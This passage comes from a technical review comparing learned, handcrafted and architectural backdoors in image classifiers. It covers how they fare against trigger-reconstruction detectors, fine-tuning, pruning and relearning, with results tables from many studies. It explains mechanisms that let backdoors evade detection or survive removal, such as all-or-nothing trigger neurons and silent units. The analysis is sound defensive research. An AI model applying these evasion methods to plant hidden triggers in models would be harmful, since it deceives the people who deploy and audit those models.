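1. Treat one class t as the possible target. Insert a pattern Δ through a mask m, as in x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ, and search for the m and Δ that minimise

   loss(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|₁

   over a set of clean images.
2. Repeat the search for every class, which gives one mask size per class.
3. Check whether any mask is abnormally small compared with the others.

The first term pushes the images into class t. The second term, |m|₁, is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the pattern replaces. The weight λ balances the two terms, and the program adjusts it during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the clean images. An attacker's mask usually covers each pixel fully or not at all, but here mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can shrink the mask gradually.

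For step 3, suppose a network has ten classes. The search finds masks of size 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 102, 103, 104 and 105 for nine of them and 20 for the tenth. The median of all ten sizes is 99.5. The distances from this median, in ascending order, are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 79.5, and their own median is 3. This number is the median absolute deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data and gives about 4.45. The anomaly index of the tenth class is then

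79.5 / 4.45 ≈ 17.9

The cut-off is 2, so Neural Cleanse flags the class as the target of a backdoor. No other class has an index above 1.3.

The ordinary standard deviation would work badly here because the outlier inflates it. In the example it is about 24, which puts the suspicious class only 3 standard deviations below the mean. With ten classes, no single outlier can be further from the mean than that, however small its mask.

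The test always compares a class's mask size with those of the other classes. If the tenth mask had a size of 92, its index would be 7.5 / 4.45, or about 1.7, and the network would pass.

### What it recovered from trained backdoors

Wang, Yao and colleagues tried the method on six networks with backdoors. Four learned their backdoors from poisoned training data, with a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were made with TrojanNN, which retrains only part of a network, and had triggers covering 7% of the image. All six networks had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The method also flagged harmless classes in two of the six networks: one class in a TrojanNN network, and 23 of the 1,283 people in a face recognition network.

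The recovered patterns were smaller than the attackers' triggers:

| Network | Size of attacker's trigger | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Poisoned, German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Poisoned, YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 |
| Poisoned, PubFig faces | 576 | 171 |
| TrojanNN, square trigger | 3,481 | 311 |
| TrojanNN, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574 |

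All the recovered patterns nevertheless had attack success rates above 97.5%. The poisoned networks therefore responded to incomplete versions of their triggers, which helps a search that improves its pattern gradually. (Why poisoned networks often respond to many patterns is a question about training, which a later section takes up.)

In the four poisoned networks, the recovered pattern was in the same place as the attacker's trigger and looked roughly like it. In the TrojanNN networks, it was in a different place, looked different and worked through largely different neurons. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that were most important to each trigger. Of the neurons in either group, 58% to 89% were in both for the poisoned networks, compared with 10% to 12% for the TrojanNN networks.

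This matters when the defender tries to repair the network. In one TrojanNN network, removing the neurons that responded most to the recovered pattern cut that pattern's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's real trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. Retraining worked better against the real trigger, cutting its success rate to 6.7% or less in all six networks. The researchers took a sample of the training images, added the recovered pattern to a fifth of them without changing the labels, and trained for one pass.

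Two ways of inserting a backdoor already gave different results in 2019, although both used training. Detecting a backdoor was also easier than recovering the attacker's own trigger.

### Larger triggers

Hong and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on their handcrafted networks that recognize handwritten digits. They chose this task because Neural Cleanse had done best on it. They used checkerboard triggers of various sizes and ran Neural Cleanse five times on each network. With triggers larger than 12 × 12 pixels, it flagged at most 10% of the handcrafted networks on average, while the attack success rate stayed above 98% and clean accuracy above 94%.

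This failure may be due to the trigger's size rather than to the backdoor being handcrafted. A 12 × 12 trigger covers 144 of the 784 pixels in these images, or 18.4%. Wang, Yao and colleagues had already reported that on poisoned digit networks their method could find triggers only up to 18% of the image. The two studies found practically the same size limit for handcrafted and learned backdoors.

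The limit follows from the outlier test and doesn't depend on how the backdoor got into the weights. A larger trigger leads to a larger recovered mask, which eventually stops standing out from the masks of the other classes. In the worked example, this happens at a size of about 91. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that detection failed in poisoned traffic-sign networks with 43 classes once the trigger grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. In the face network, which has 1,283 classes, they could still detect triggers covering 39%. They explain that harmless classes tend to need larger masks in networks with more classes, so a backdoor's mask can be larger and still stand out.

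The two experiments on digits differ in both trigger and architecture, since one used white squares in a convolutional network and the other used checkerboards in a fully connected one. Hong and colleagues describe only handcrafted networks in their account of the test. A test of the effect of handcrafting would have to compare poisoned and handcrafted networks that have the same trigger, at a trigger size Neural Cleanse can normally detect.

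Detection also fell when the attackers accepted a lower attack success rate. This is probably because Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on at least 99% of images, so if the attacker's trigger works on fewer, the search has to add pixels to reach that threshold. A learned backdoor with a low success rate should be harder to detect for the same reason.

Hong and colleagues' stated aim was to show that defence research assumes a limited attacker, and the result does support that. Neural Cleanse makes other assumptions that also don't depend on whether a backdoor is handcrafted or learned. It assumes that most classes are clean. When Wang, Yao and colleagues put separate learned backdoors into more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes, the outlier test became unreliable, even though the search still recovered the correct trigger for each of them. The method also assumes that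 a trigger works on images of every class. To find a backdoor that affects only one class of image, the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes, which multiplies the computation required.

### The same search on both kinds of backdoor

Hong and colleagues made a better comparison in Appendix H, using a different search taken from Sun, Agarwal and Kolter. The search starts with 16 test images and changes each one over 100 small steps, following the gradient towards a wrong answer while keeping the total change within a fixed distance. For the convolutional networks, the researchers added a denoiser so that the search would not settle on changes too faint for people to see. They then cut a 4 × 4 patch out of the altered images, pasted it onto the whole test set, and counted how often the network gave the target class.

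The table shows how often the recovered patches worked.

| Network | Images | Attacker's trigger | Learned backdoor | Handcrafted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SVHN | Square | 97% | 19% |
| Fully connected | SVHN | Checkerboard | 84% | 18% |
| Fully connected | SVHN | Random | 70% | 19% |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Square | 44% | 13% |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 65% | 13% |
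| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Random | 91% | 13% |
| Convolutional | SVHN | Checkerboard | 47% | 23% |
| Convolutional | SVHN | Random | 44% | 20% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 18% | 16% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Random | 14% | 15% |

A patch with no effect would score roughly 10% here, so most of the patches from handcrafted networks had almost no effect. In the fully connected networks, patches from learned backdoors scored far higher in all six comparisons. Trigger size cannot explain the gap, since both kinds of backdoor used the same small triggers.

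The gap is smaller in the convolutional networks, which are closer to what people use for images. For SVHN, the study gives two different success rates for learned backdoors, about 27% in the text and 44–47% in the table. If the lower figure is right, there is almost no difference from the handcrafted networks. For CIFAR-10, the search failed on both kinds of backdoor, so the near-equal numbers do not show that they are equally easy to reconstruct. A better search might reconstruct one kind more often than the other. The attackers had also used gradients to adjust the trigger patterns of the handcrafted CIFAR-10 networks, which further weakens that comparison.

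The researchers used 4 × 4 patches because they knew the size of the triggers. A real defender would not know this size, and might do worse on the learned backdoors than the table suggests.

A hidden trigger may be only part of the reason for the gap, because gradient searches over pixels were less effective on the handcrafted networks in general. Hong and colleagues also used gradients to alter test images so that the networks would make any mistake, whether or not it involved the backdoor. On SVHN, the fully connected networks with handcrafted backdoors still classified 37–39% of the altered images correctly, compared with 13% for those with learned backdoors. The study gives no figures for clean networks in this test, so it is unclear whether poisoning had made the networks more fragile or handcrafting had made their gradients less useful. Greater resistance to altered images also didn't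 always make triggers harder to recover. In the convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, the handcrafted versions classified 61–62% of the altered images correctly, against 15% for the learned ones, yet the recovered patches worked about equally badly in both.

### A path without a gradient

With DFBA there is a definite reason why a search should fail. The toy neuron from the first section shows the principle:

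h = max(0, x2 − x1 − 0.5)

Suppose a search starts from an image in which both pixels are mid-grey, so x1 and x2 are 0.5. The sum in the brackets is −0.5 and h is 0. If the search brightens x2 to 0.6, the sum rises to −0.4, but h is still 0. The gradient of h is zero at both points, which gives the search no indication that brightening x2 further would help. The neuron responds only when x2 exceeds x1 by more than 0.5.

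With two pixels, a few random guesses would solve the problem. The first neuron of DFBA's path reads all the pixels of the trigger, and Cao and Jia show that it is active only if

Σ |wₙ(xₙ − δₙ)| < λ

The sum runs over the trigger's pixels. For pixel n, δₙ is the trigger's value, xₙ is the image's value, and wₙ is the neuron's weight. λ is a small threshold, unrelated to the λ in Neural Cleanse. An image has to match almost the whole trigger at once, so a half-finished trigger has the same effect as no trigger.

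Poisoned networks are different in this respect, at least in the *Neural Cleanse* experiments. A pattern with a mask size of 12 could replace a 16-pixel trigger, and a search that has part of the pattern right can get feedback on whether its next change is an improvement. However, the attackers chose DFBA's all-or-nothing response, which is not required by the definition of a handcrafted backdoor.

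Cao and Jia turn the argument into two propositions. They compare the network with a clean version, made by removing the path's neurons. If a detector uses only the network's outputs for a set of images, and none of those images activates the path, it must return the same result for both networks. The same is true of a detector that uses only the gradient of the outputs with respect to the input.

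The second proposition applies to Neural Cleanse only if the proposition's condition holds for every altered image in the search, not just for the clean images the search starts from. The mask and pattern change at every step, and if they came close enough to the trigger, the neuron would become active and the search would have a gradient to follow. The proposition does not rule this out, but it shows that the backdoor provides no gradient toward the trigger until the neuron is active.

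Cao and Jia report that DFBA evaded Neural Cleanse in their experiments. On handwritten digits, they found it more resistant than Hong and colleagues' attack across three defences, including Neural Cleanse. They did not include a poisoned baseline, saying that Hong and colleagues had already shown handcrafting to be more robust than poisoning. For Neural Cleanse, that earlier evidence comes from the experiment with large triggers.

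Cao and Jia call their backdoors "provably undetectable" only by several leading methods. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that neither DFBA nor Hong and colleagues' attack comes with a guarantee against every efficient detector. DFBA's propositions cover detectors that use outputs or input gradients. DFBScanner uses neither, so its success against DFBA does not contradict them.

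### Searching in feature space

Neural Cleanse also assumes that a trigger replaces a limited set of pixels. WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, has no small patch to find. Later methods therefore use the activations inside the network, its feature space, to guide the search. Xu and Koffas describe three of them:

- **FeatureRE** relies on the observation that images with and without a trigger often form separate groups in feature space. It adds a constraint on the features to the search, so that the trigger no longer has to be a small patch.
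- **UNICORN** adds a transformation function, which lets the search work in other spaces too. One example is the numerical space used by attacks that alter the precision of pixel values.
- **BTI-DBF** trains a second network to generate triggers. The generated image should differ as much as possible from the original in the features related to the backdoor and as little as possible in the ordinary ones. It does not need a separate search for every class.

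The wider search does not always find more. Yu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE on the 1,200 learned backdoors and 210 clean networks of their smaller benchmark, with the following true and false positive rates:

| Images | Backdoored / clean networks | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 / 22 | 100% / 0% | 75% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 180 / 66 | 52.8% / 18.2% | 26.7% / 13.6% |
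| Traffic signs | 720 / 78 | 54.2% / 12.8% | 37.1% / 14.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 280 / 44 | 69.6% / 15.9% | 69.3% / 15.9% |

The MNIST backdoors all had simple patch triggers, which Neural Cleanse was designed to find. The other datasets included warped, blended and nearly invisible triggers, and Neural Cleanse missed between 30% and 47% of the backdoors on those datasets. Yu and colleagues give its overall true positive rate as 45.3%, but the rows of their table work out to about 58%. The higher figure gives Neural Cleanse a distinguishing advantage of 0.45, compared with 0.31 for FeatureRE and 0.96 for DFBScanner on the same networks.

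To save time on traffic signs and TinyImageNet, the researchers gave the searches the presumed target class instead of having them examine every class. They expected this to make little difference to accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a full search would have taken more than a day per network with Neural Cleanse and about 14 hours with FeatureRE, while DFBScanner needed about a millisecond.

Many learned backdoors escape trigger reconstruction without any handcrafting, and an attacker who controls the training can aim for this. Xu and Koffas report that their learned backdoor, Grond, which spreads its effect over many channels, got past five detection methods, including Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF.

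BTI-DBF has also been tested on both kinds of backdoor. Xu and Koffas used it to recover triggers from CIFAR-10 networks with 11 learned backdoors and with the handcrafted backdoor DFBA, then retrained each network to ignore the recovered trigger. Attack success rates fell to between 1% and 22% for eight of the learned backdoors, including BadNets (13%) and WaNet (5%). DFBA still worked on 100% of images, but so did two of the learned backdoors, Blend and AdvDoor, and a third, Narcissus, stayed at 98%.

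DFBA's result fits the argument about gradients. BTI-DBF evaluates its triggers by their features, but its generator still has to produce an image that activates the first neuron of the path. The test does not prove that the search failed, because the retraining could have failed instead. The three learned backdoors show that an attack can survive this defence without such a neuron.

### A matched test of DFBA

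The closest comparison between DFBA and learned backdoors uses MM-BD, which is related to trigger reconstruction but does not try to recover the trigger. It starts from random noise and uses gradients to search for inputs that raise one class's logit as far as possible above the others. A class is suspicious if this margin becomes abnormally large. The table shows how many backdoored networks MM-BD flagged when Yu and colleagues applied it to DFBA, bit-flip attacks and learned backdoors with patch triggers. The learned backdoors in the VGG16 rows used adaptive patches, which make triggered images harder to separate from clean ones inside the network.

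| Network and images | Learned | Gradient-guided (bit flips) | Handcrafted (DFBA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 8 of 32 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 31 of 40 | not tested | 0 of 22 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| VGG16, traffic signs | 0 of 12 | not tested | 1 of 22 |

On traffic signs, MM-BD found most of the learned backdoors in ResNet18 and none of the handcrafted ones. On CIFAR-10, it found so few learned backdoors in ResNet18 that ten DFBA networks are not enough to establish a difference. In VGG16, it missed all the learned backdoors as well. Across both architectures, it flagged 2 of the 64 DFBA networks and 10 of the 52 clean ones in the same experiment, so a flagged network was, if anything, more likely to be clean than an unflagged one.

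By contrast, the row test from the previous section caught all 32 of these DFBA backdoors on ResNet18. A ResNet18 with DFBA is therefore easy to recognise from its last layer but very hard to recognise by searching for suspicious inputs.

A search could also start in the middle of the network. DFBA's first neuron blocks the gradient between the pixels and the later layers, but a method that adjusts a later layer's activations directly avoids this block. FreeEagle, another detector in the benchmark, optimises artificial activations for the later part of the network and looks for classes with unusually high logits. It found 37.9% of the learned backdoors, with a false positive rate of 12.4%. Yu and colleagues did not test it on DFBA, where it might do better than a search that starts from pixels.

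## What survives fine-tuning and pruning

A defender who finds no unusual weights and no trigger can still try to remove a possible backdoor by fine-tuning or pruning the network.

In the most direct comparison, handcrafted backdoors survived fine-tuning slightly better than learned ones. They survived pruning better on one dataset and worse on another. Both differences are much smaller than the variation among learned backdoors, some of which disappear after a little fine-tuning while others survive almost every defence.

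### Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor alone

Suppose a unit computes h = max(0, w · x + b) from its input x and passes the result to one logit through a weight v. Let g be the rate at which the loss changes with that logit. On an example where w · x + b is positive, the gradients are

- g · h for the outgoing weight v
- g · v · x for the incoming weights w
- g · v for the bias b

If w · x + b is negative, h is zero, and so are the gradients for the unit's outgoing weight, incoming weights and bias. If a unit is off on every clean example, gradient steps on those examples therefore leave all three unchanged. The toy neuron from the first section would keep its weight of 20 to the target class's logit.

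Weight decay, which many training programs use, can still weaken such a backdoor, but only slowly. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whether or not the weight has a gradient. With a step size of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, both common values, 2,000 steps reduce a weight of 20 to about 19.8.

Fine-tuning can also disable the backdoor by changing the rest of the network. Unless the unit is in the first layer, its input comes from earlier layers, which may change so that the trigger no longer activates the unit. Other units may also raise the correct class's logit so much that the backdoor no longer changes the prediction.

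An attacker who writes the weights can keep the backdoor units off for clean images. Hong and colleagues lowered the biases of their chosen units until clean images hardly activated them. DFBA is stricter, because its path responds only to images that match almost the whole trigger. Cao and Jia prove that fine-tuning cannot remove the DFBA backdoor.

### Learned backdoors can be silent too

The same argument appeared earlier in work on learned backdoors. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, pointed out that a poisoned network's accuracy on clean inputs does not depend on neurons that only the trigger activates, so fine-tuning has no reason to change them. They tested this on three networks, with these attack success rates:

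| Network and trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits, noise pattern | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| US traffic signs, sticky note | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The traffic-sign backdoor had no target class, so any wrong answer counted as a success.

Fine-tuning barely affected the traffic-sign backdoor, as the argument predicts, but it completely removed the one in the face network. That network's last convolutional layer had clearly visible backdoor neurons, whose average activation on clean images was near zero. But such neurons can still be active on some clean images, and fine-tuning could also change the earlier layers.

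*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the loss on clean and triggered images while fine-tuning networks with four learned backdoors. The networks often stayed in a region where the backdoor still worked, because fine-tuning minimises only the loss on clean images. *BAN* (2024) likewise attributes the backdoor's survival to clean data not activating it. It adds noise to the neurons during fine-tuning so that backdoor neurons cause errors that training can correct.

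Missing gradients may not fully explain why backdoors survive fine-tuning. *PBP* (2024), a study of malware classifiers, reports that fine-tuning on clean data often returned a model to its backdoored function. A unit that receives no gradient would not change, so the clean data itself may have helped restore the backdoor in these models.

### Fine-tuning both kinds

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of backdoored network for five epochs on the entire test set. The table shows attack success rates before and after.

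| Network | Images | Trigger | Learned | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | Square | 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Fully connected | MNIST | Checkerboard | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Fully connected | SVHN | Square | 93% → 91% | 96% → 95% |
| Fully connected | SVHN | Checkerboard | 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Fully connected | SVHN | Random | 99% → 98% | 100% → 100% |
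| Convolutional | SVHN | Checkerboard | 96% → 97% | 100% → 98% |
| Convolutional | SVHN | Random | 98% → 97% | 99% → 97% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Square | 99% → 90% | 99% → 95% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 98% → 82% | 97% → 88% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Random | 99% → 85% | 96% → 89% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Watermark | 100% → 96% | 100% → 92% |
| Inception-ResNetV1 | PubFigs | Watermark | 97% → 94% | 99% → 98% |

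After fine-tuning, the handcrafted backdoor had the higher rate in nine of the twelve cases, the learned backdoor in one, and they tied in two. The average gap was 2 percentage points, part of which existed before fine-tuning. For the square trigger on SVHN, for example, the handcrafted backdoor led by 3 points before fine-tuning and by 4 afterwards. Fine-tuning clearly changed the gap only in the CIFAR-10 networks, where the handcrafted backdoors lost 5 to 7 points less than the learned ones with three of the triggers and 4 points more with the watermark.

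More importantly, both kinds of backdoor survived fine-tuning. Every learned backdoor still worked on at least 82% of images, although none was designed to withstand fine-tuning. The handcrafted backdoors did only slightly better, even though their biases were chosen for that purpose.

Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor may depend on how long it runs and how the network was trained. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) ran defences in BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for learned backdoors, and counted a backdoor as removed if its attack success rate fell to 5% or less. Fine-tuning removed the BadNets backdoor from all 11 networks trained the benchmark's way. With the same fine-tuning settings, it removed the backdoor from only 1 of 8 networks trained with the paper's own setup.

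The step-size schedule used in the original training also mattered. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a related method called NAD removed BadNets in 33 of 33 cases when the step size had gradually decreased, but in only 15 of 33 when it had stayed constant. On four other learned backdoors, the same three defences succeeded in 1 of 69 cases. Because results vary this much, a gap of a few points in one experiment is weak evidence about handcrafting.

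### Pruning

Fine-pruning tries to remove the silent units that fine-tuning cannot reach. In Liu and colleagues' version, the defender runs clean inputs through the network, records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer, and removes the least active channels one at a time. The process goes through roughly three phases:

1. The first channels to go respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changes.
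2. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate falls.
3. The defender then reaches channels that clean inputs need. Clean accuracy falls, and the defender stops.

In Liu and colleagues' three networks, the backdoor failed suddenly once they had pruned between 68% and 82% of the channels. A defender who does not have the trigger cannot observe this failure and must use clean accuracy to decide when to stop. Stopping once clean accuracy had fallen about 4 points left attack success rates of 0%, 13% and 35% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning after pruning restores some of the lost accuracy.

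However, learned backdoors do not have to use silent units. Liu and colleagues also trained networks in which the backdoor shared its neurons with normal behaviour. In the face network, this backdoor kept working until pruning had pushed clean accuracy below 23%. But sharing neurons also exposes the backdoor to fine-tuning, because clean images now produce gradients in its neurons. In the traffic-sign network, the attack success rate after fine-tuning alone was 41.9% for this version, compared with 92.1% for the ordinary one.

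Hong and colleagues pruned convolutional filters in networks with both kinds of backdoor until clean accuracy had dropped by 5%. The attack success rates were then:

| Images | Trigger | Learned | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Checkerboard | 69% | 96% |
| SVHN | Random | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 95% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 93% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 96% | 82% |
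| CIFAR-10 | Watermark | 98% | 81% |

The handcrafted backdoors did better in both SVHN cases and worse in all four CIFAR-10 cases. This may have more to do with how the attackers built them than with the images. For SVHN, the attackers wrote new filters into the convolutional layers and replaced any that pruning would have removed. For CIFAR-10, they adjusted the trigger so that existing filters would respond to it, and made their edits in the later, fully connected layers. Pruning could then remove some of the filters the trigger relied on.

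The figures may also reflect pruning alone, because all four learned CIFAR-10 backdoors have higher rates here than in the fine-tuning test. That would be surprising if the networks had also been fine-tuned.

Hong and colleagues pruned only convolutional filters, so their test left out the fully connected units that they had made nearly inactive on clean images. This inactivity protects a unit from fine-tuning, but it also makes the unit an obvious candidate for pruning if the defender prunes its layer. The attacker's aim of surviving fine-tuning therefore conflicts with the aim of surviving pruning, whether the backdoor is handcrafted or learned.

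Later pruning methods do not depend on neurons being silent. Wu and Wang introduced adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) in 2021. It perturbs the neurons' weights to find neurons that easily push clean images into the wrong class, then removes them. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested ANP on eight learned backdoors in ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10. The attack success rate fell below 5% for six backdoors and to 12% for a seventh, but stayed at 97.5% for Narcissus. Narcissus leaves the labels of its poisoned images correct, and the network learns the trigger mixed with genuine features of the target class.

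CLP, which prunes channels with high sensitivity bounds, did even worse against Refool, a backdoor with the same kind of mixing. CLP cut clean accuracy to 24%, and the trigger still worked on every image. Pruning results also vary in language models. When *ToxScreen* pruned them, one backdoor weakened faster than the model's general abilities, while another was spread at least as widely as those abilities.

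### Random noise and clipping

A cruder approach is to change the weights indiscriminately. Hong and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of their handcrafted networks, increasing it until clean accuracy fell by 5%. Every backdoor still had an attack success rate of at least 98%, averaged over five runs. They then capped the size of all parameters, lowering the cap until clean accuracy fell by 5%, and the attack success rates were between 86% and 100%.

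Hong and colleagues chose the noise and clipping tests because noise might drown out the tiny, widely spread changes made by some gradient-guided edits, and clipping would undo the few very large changes made by others. The handcrafted backdoors had neither weakness. Hong and colleagues did not test learned backdoors, so the results cannot show that handcrafting helped. They also did not retrain the networks after adding noise. Liu and colleagues had suggested adding noise and then fine-tuning, since with enough noise this amounts to training a new network from scratch.

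### Does the backdoor come back?

A low attack success rate after a defence does not prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained networks that various defences had apparently cleaned. They used 1,000 images for five epochs, and a few of the images carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The attack success rate rose again, to about 82% on average for networks treated with ANP, a pruning method, and 85% for those treated with FST, a fine-tuning method. Networks that had never had a backdoor hardly learned one from the same images.

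Retraining also did not restore the backdoor after what Min and colleagues call exact purification, in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes on triggered images with correct labels. In one set of ResNet18 networks, retraining raised the average attack success rate from 1.3% to only 2.2%.

To find out why, they mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the cleaned one, W₁:

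W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

The interpolated network is the cleaned one at t = 1 and moves back towards the backdoored one as t falls. With most defences, the attack success rate was above 20% again once t fell below 0.5. After exact purification, it stayed low until t fell below about 0.2. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary defences leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored network, and they propose a method, PAM, that moves them further away.

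Removing a backdoor may leave traces of it in the network. According to *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), a clean network needed 15 epochs of poisoned training to reach an 82% attack success rate, while networks that had learned and then lost the same backdoor passed that rate in 3 to 6 epochs. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) introduced a measure of how much of a backdoor remains and found remnants in defended models.

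Zhu and colleagues repeated the relearning test on ten learned backdoors. The table gives the average attack success rates. SAU and BI-BAU both train the network on deliberately altered images, and BI-BAU is Zhu and colleagues' own method.

| Defence | After the defence | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 0.4% | 10% |
| BI-BAU | 4% | 12% |
| PAM | 13% | 45% |
| ANP | 17% | 51% |
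| BTI-DBF | 25% | 68% |
| SAU | 11% | 78% |

How fast a backdoor returns is an imperfect measure of how much of it was left. Refool returned to 71% even after fine-tuning with its real trigger, so a network may learn some triggers quickly. Results also vary between studies. Min and colleagues found that BadNets reached only about 4% when they retrained a ResNet18 cleaned with PAM, but Zhu and colleagues measured 58%. SAU has the worst figure in the table after relearning, but *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) found it the most resistant of three defences to attempts to reactivate the backdoor by changing the input instead of the weights.

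These studies all used learned backdoors. Pruning might delete the narrow path of a handcrafted backdoor completely, leaving nothing for relearning to restore, but this remains untested. A defender could not use relearning to check a suspect network, because the test requires examples of the trigger.

### What a defence costs

Defences can also damage a network's ordinary performance, and researchers usually report this damage as the drop in the backdoored network's clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues argue that this figure is misleading because the same defence might change the accuracy of any network, backdoored or not. They therefore train a never-poisoned twin with the same recipe and random seed but at most ten poisoned images, too few for the backdoor to work, and apply the same defence to both networks. The twin's loss of accuracy, which they call the tare, is damage unrelated to a backdoor.

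For BadNets, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.01 percentage points in the backdoored networks and 0.13 in their clean twins. SAU lowered it by 1.39 points in the backdoored networks but 2.70 in the twins, so the published figure understates SAU's effect on a clean network. The loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning lowered a clean network's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data, but by only 0.28 points with all of it.

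Some defences appear to improve a network. For three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks, including WaNet, the configuration keeps the step size constant throughout training, which leaves the network undertrained. Fine-tuning then raises its accuracy by completing the training. Three defences based on fine-tuning raised the accuracy of WaNet's clean twins by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues changed only the step-size schedule, the same defences lowered accuracy by an average of 0.78 points.

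The same caution applies to Hong and colleagues' observation that fine-tuning often raised the accuracy of their handcrafted networks, in some cases back to that of the original. Fine-tuning may have repaired damage from the edit, but it would also improve an undertrained clean network. Applying the same fine-tuning to the clean network that the attacker started from, and measuring its accuracy, would separate the two effects.

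### Removal without detection

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, treats detection and removal as separate tasks. A defender can fine-tune or prune every network they download without learning which ones had backdoors. Without the trigger, they cannot measure the attack success rate, so they also cannot tell whether fine-tuning or pruning removed a backdoor.

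Whether this makes sense depends partly on how common backdoors are. If a network has one with probability p, Xu and colleagues give the expected loss of accuracy as

(1 − p) × loss of a clean network + p × loss of a backdoored network

If 1% of networks are backdoored (p = 1%), then on the BadNets figures routine fine-tuning would lower performance by about 0.14 points on average. The I-BAU defence would lower it by about 5.7 points, because clean networks lose 5.70 points and backdoored ones lose 3.85. When backdoors are rare, nearly all of the total loss occurs in clean networks.

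Repairing only suspicious networks would avoid much of this accuracy loss if the detector were reliable. But in Xu and colleagues' experiments, Neural Cleanse flagged 16 of 50 twin networks that had never been poisoned. Forcing Neural Cleanse to repair a clean twin lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points.

A backdoor can be hard to remove and easy to find, or the reverse. DFBA survives fine-tuning, yet DFBScanner identified all 64 DFBA networks from their last layer. WaNet's trigger contains no small patch for Neural Cleanse to reconstruct, but ANP reduced its attack success rate to 0.4% in Zhu and colleagues' test. So the fact that handcrafted backdoors survived fine-tuning in Hong and colleagues' test is not evidence that they are hard to detect.

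Trying to remove a backdoor before checking for it can also make detection harder. If a defender fine-tunes a network before comparing it with a reference model, the new changes obscure any small handcrafted edit.

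## Backdoors placed in the architecture

The most thorough way to remove a backdoor from a network's weights is to retrain the same architecture from random weights. This does not remove an architectural backdoor, which is in the network's graph of operations (the calculations the network performs and the connections between them).

A network with an architectural backdoor can have the same weights as a clean one, so inspecting the weights may not reveal the backdoor. But the computation graph is much smaller than the weights, and people and programs can read it. A defender who knows what the graph should look like may find an architectural backdoor more easily than a learned or handcrafted one. Without a known design for comparison, reviewers seem to miss it more often than not, though only small studies have tested this.

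### A path that does not depend on the weights

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, introduced the attack. Write an ordinary image classifier as g(h(x)), where h(x) stands for the activations that the early layers produce and g for the late layers. The attacker changes it to

g(h(x) + d(x))

The added term d(x) is a trigger detector built from operations with no trainable parameters. It is close to zero for an ordinary image and very large for an image with the trigger. A large value outweighs the activations from the early layers, so the network's output no longer depends on what the image shows.

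The trigger was a 3 × 3 checkerboard. The detector multiplies a measure of the near-white pixels in a small region by a measure of the near-black ones, and the product is large only where both occur together. The detector must take the original image as input, because the attacker cannot know how several layers that have not yet been trained will transform a checkerboard. The graph therefore has a visible connection that runs from the input past the early layers.

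The attacker also cannot predict how the late layers will process the large value, so the basic version causes wrong answers but cannot target a chosen class. In a variant that sends the signal to only one output, the trigger produced the chosen class every time, even after retraining. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that this variant's unusual output layer is much easier to spot.

### After retraining from scratch

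The first experiment compared the three kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10 without retraining. Each row shows the best of 50 trained networks. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Backdoor | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Learned (BadNets) | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
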